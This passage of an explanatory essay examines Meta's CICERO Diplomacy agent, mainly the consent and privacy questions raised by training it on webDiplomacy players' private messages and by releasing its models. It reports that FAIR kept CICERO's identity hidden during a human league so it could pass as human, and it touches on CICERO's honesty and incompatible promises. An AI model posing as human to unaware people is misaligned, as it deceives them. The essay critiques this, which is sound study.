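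After CICERO's release, a newcomer wrote in the 2021 thread that press coverage of Meta's research had introduced them to the game. A member wrote in *Bots are broken tonight* that they looked forward to playing against CICERO. These few posts are by people who were using the site at the time, and former players may have felt differently.

The clearest public statement about the messages came much later, in a note dated 2 June 2025. In it, webDiplomacy disclosed that it had given "redacted and anonymized press/messages" to research organisations for AI training and research, under strict confidentiality agreements with time limits, and said that this "helps fund the project". According to the site, its *Donations* page had told visitors for about two decades that it wasn't right to "sell your private data to third parties". In the same note, webDiplomacy warned that this policy, which also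 ruled out advertising and charges for extra features, had become hard to sustain.

The note doesn't name Meta or date the transfers. If Meta was one of the organisations, it probably gave the site money or something else of value in return. Whether that breaks the old promise depends on what "private data" means. The site could argue that messages without names or contact details no longer count, but many players would probably still consider a one-to-one conversation private. The note appeared more than two years after CICERO's release, so it couldn't have informed the players in the corpus unless an earlier version of the page had a similar note.

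webDiplomacy's *Rulebook*, as it stood in June 2025, has no clause about AI research or sharing messages. It does give every member "a right to privacy and to remain as anonymous as they wish", though this appears in a rule against posting other members' personal details on the forum. The site also welcomes school groups, and its advice to teachers mentions teenagers. Some of the messages in the corpus may therefore come from minors, but Bakhtin and colleagues don't discuss this or say whether the export included school games.

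They do write that the website notifies users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes allow play against bots, but they don't quote the notice or say where it appeared. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog post from the day of Meta's announcement, says the site's terms of service included a warning about automated players, but doesn't quote it either. Neither the 2025 rulebook nor webDiplomacy's 2025 home page contains such a notice, though it may have been on another page or in an earlier version of these. Even a prominent notice of this kind would have told players only that they might meet a bot, not that a company might train one on their private messages.

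### Why didn't FAIR tell the league players?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they kept CICERO's identity secret during the league for two reasons. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human, and they expected disclosure to make the test unfair, because opponents who knew which player was the bot could refuse to work with it or go out of their way to help it. In FAIR's earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried, often without success, to identify the bot so they could attack it.

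After the experiments, FAIR told all participants that they had played with an AI, asked for their consent to publish the conversations, and gave them ways to contact the researchers. Players could refuse publication, but it was too late to decline to take part in the experiment.

The secrecy doesn't seem to have upset the players whose reactions are public. In the team's Q&A on Reddit, MetaAI_Official said the league was the work of members of the online Diplomacy community, and one team member said that, based on personal feedback, it had been "a really fun event". One opponent cheerfully reported doing better than CICERO in two games out of three. But players who were annoyed may have been less likely to give the team feedback or join the Q&A.

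FAIR could have asked for consent in advance without revealing which player was the bot. It had already recruited people openly to test a bot in the paid tournament. If told about the bot, players might have spent the league looking for it, but they might not have found it. According to the same blog post, Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, said CICERO was sometimes surprisingly hard to spot in internal games, even for people who knew what clues to look for.

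The post suggests repeating the study with an explicit warning. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games that came close to this. The games involved 200 hours of play and more than 27,000 messages, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). People were more willing to lie to the known bot, which supports FAIR's expectation that disclosure changes how they behave. But these games don't show what would happen if six people united against one known bot, because each game included several copies of CICERO.

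### Who else could use the messages?

Meta addressed access to the messages twice within about a week, in the supplement to the *Science* paper and in Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022), a call for research on cooperation between people and AI.

| | Bakhtin and colleagues | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The webDiplomacy messages | Over 40,000 games with nearly 13 million messages |
| Who gets access | The paper's authors | Researchers whose proposals Meta accepts |
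| Purpose | "solely for the purposes of this research effort" | New projects on topics such as negotiation, theory of mind and AI safety |
| Public release | Ruled out | Not offered |

The call opened on 15 November 2022, a week before Meta announced CICERO, and closed on 24 February 2023. Meta pointed researchers to the call in that announcement. Applicants had to belong to an accredited academic institution or a recognised non-governmental organisation and submit a one- to two-page project summary with a one-year timeline.

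According to both statements, the messages wouldn't become public, but the statements are harder to reconcile on who could use the messages and why. The supplement uses the past tense ("was restricted"), so it may describe only the period when FAIR was building CICERO. But a player who read it would reasonably conclude that nobody else would get the messages, even though Meta was already inviting applications for them.

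In the call, Meta promised further terms for successful applicants, which may have included confidentiality. The call doesn't mention the players' consent or explain that the site had redacted the messages. Meta was offering outside researchers the private messages of webDiplomacy's users, but it ruled out access to data from its own services, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Meta AI planned to notify applicants around 10 March 2023, but the call doesn't show whether anyone received an award. Li and colleagues used messages from the corpus in their 2025 study of negotiation tactics, but they may not have obtained them through an award from Meta, because webDiplomacy has also supplied messages to research organisations itself.

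### What did Meta release?

Meta released CICERO's code, its trained models and some of its league games, but not the training corpus. Anyone could download the code, but the models required a password that Meta gave out by e-mail. MetaAI_Official said that the team had no plans to host CICERO for the public, but that people could run it on their own private copy of webDiplomacy, whose code is also open.

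The league games include only conversations with players who agreed to publication. In one game linked in *FullPressGPT* (2023), a thread on the site's forum, CICERO played England and only Austria and Germany had consented, so readers can't see what CICERO told the other four players. This limits the study of CICERO's honesty, because detecting incompatible promises may require reading both conversations. The players who consented may also have had friendlier games than those who didn't.

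Other researchers can test CICERO's behaviour with these materials, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did. They can also repeat the self-play training, starting from the released models. Without the corpus, they can't retrain the dialogue or intent models from scratch. They also can't look for personal details that the redaction missed, or check whether the turns FAIR removed as probable lies contained any lies.

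Hardware was another obstacle. During the league, CICERO used a separate machine for its conversations with each of the six other players and a seventh to update its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues list eight graphics processors per machine, or 56 in total. By December 2023, kestasjk (2023) reported in *Bot Talk* running a version on a consumer gaming computer, though it could handle only a few games at a time.

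So a bot trained on the players' messages ended up playing on the same site. The owner described it as a beta version and switched off the option to start new games with it whenever enough were running. Members posting in early 2024 thought it had gone, but the 2025 note on the donations page mentions full-press bots running on two expensive graphics cards, partly funded by income from sharing messages. It is unclear from the note whether these bots were still CICERO.

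Releasing the models was a way of reusing the players' messages. A dialogue model's parameters come from training on what people wrote, so the model can keep producing text like theirs after the researchers lose access to the originals. The model remains even if the researchers delete the data when a confidentiality agreement expires, or if a player later asks the site to delete their messages.

Releasing the models also makes it harder to prevent leaks of any personal details they memorised, since someone running the code can switch off FAIR's output filters. Requiring a password let Meta decide who received the models, but gave it little control over what recipients did with them. Nobody is known to have extracted a player's details this way, and the redaction makes it less likely that there is much to find. But the supplement's promise to keep the message data private doesn't cover everything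 Meta derived from it.

### Was the site's permission enough?

Meta licensed the data from webDiplomacy, which is very different from copying messages without permission. The site stored the conversations, and its owner knew the community and could set conditions such as redaction. But the site could license only the rights it had. The players wrote the messages, so whether the site had the right to pass them on depends on the terms they accepted when they joined. The 2025 rulebook contains no such permission. Other terms may have granted it, but a clause that few players read would support Meta's legal position more than the claim that players had agreed.

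What players could reasonably expect also matters. They knew that the site stored their messages, and the rules against abusive messages implied that moderators might sometimes read them. A large company training a language model on everything they wrote goes considerably further. Players who knew about the bots might have guessed that researchers would use their moves, but private messages, unlike moves, aren't shown to everyone in the game.

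The best argument in Meta's favour is probably that most of the messages are low-stakes. An old offer to support an army into Burgundy is unlikely to embarrass anyone, and with the names removed, few people could trace it to its author. But players also chatted about their lives, and ordinary details can together identify someone even if none of them looks like personal information. Redaction also doesn't help players who object to Meta using their messages at all, perhaps because they don't want to help it build AI.

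In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that "legitimate interests" can sometimes justify training AI on personal data without consent. The developer must show that the training is necessary and that people's interests don't outweigh its own, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with identities removed isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. That November, the European Commission proposed stating in law that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests, with safeguards including a right to object. All of this came after CICERO, and none of it is a ruling on webDiplomacy or Meta.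 It also isn't certain that European law applied to the transfer.

Asking each player for consent would have been difficult. Many accounts were old, and FAIR couldn't contact their owners because it didn't know who they were. Each conversation also had two authors, so if one player refused, FAIR might have had to remove that player's conversations with all six others, leaving gaps in the histories it used for training.

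webDiplomacy could have told its members before handing over their messages. Its rules require them to keep a working e-mail address so that moderators can reach them. The site could have e-mailed them, posted a notice on the forum and given them a few weeks to opt out. Some former players would have missed the notice, and the corpus might have ended up slightly smaller. The licence and the redaction are good reasons to think that CICERO's training did the players little harm, but they are poor substitutes for telling the players how their messages would be used.
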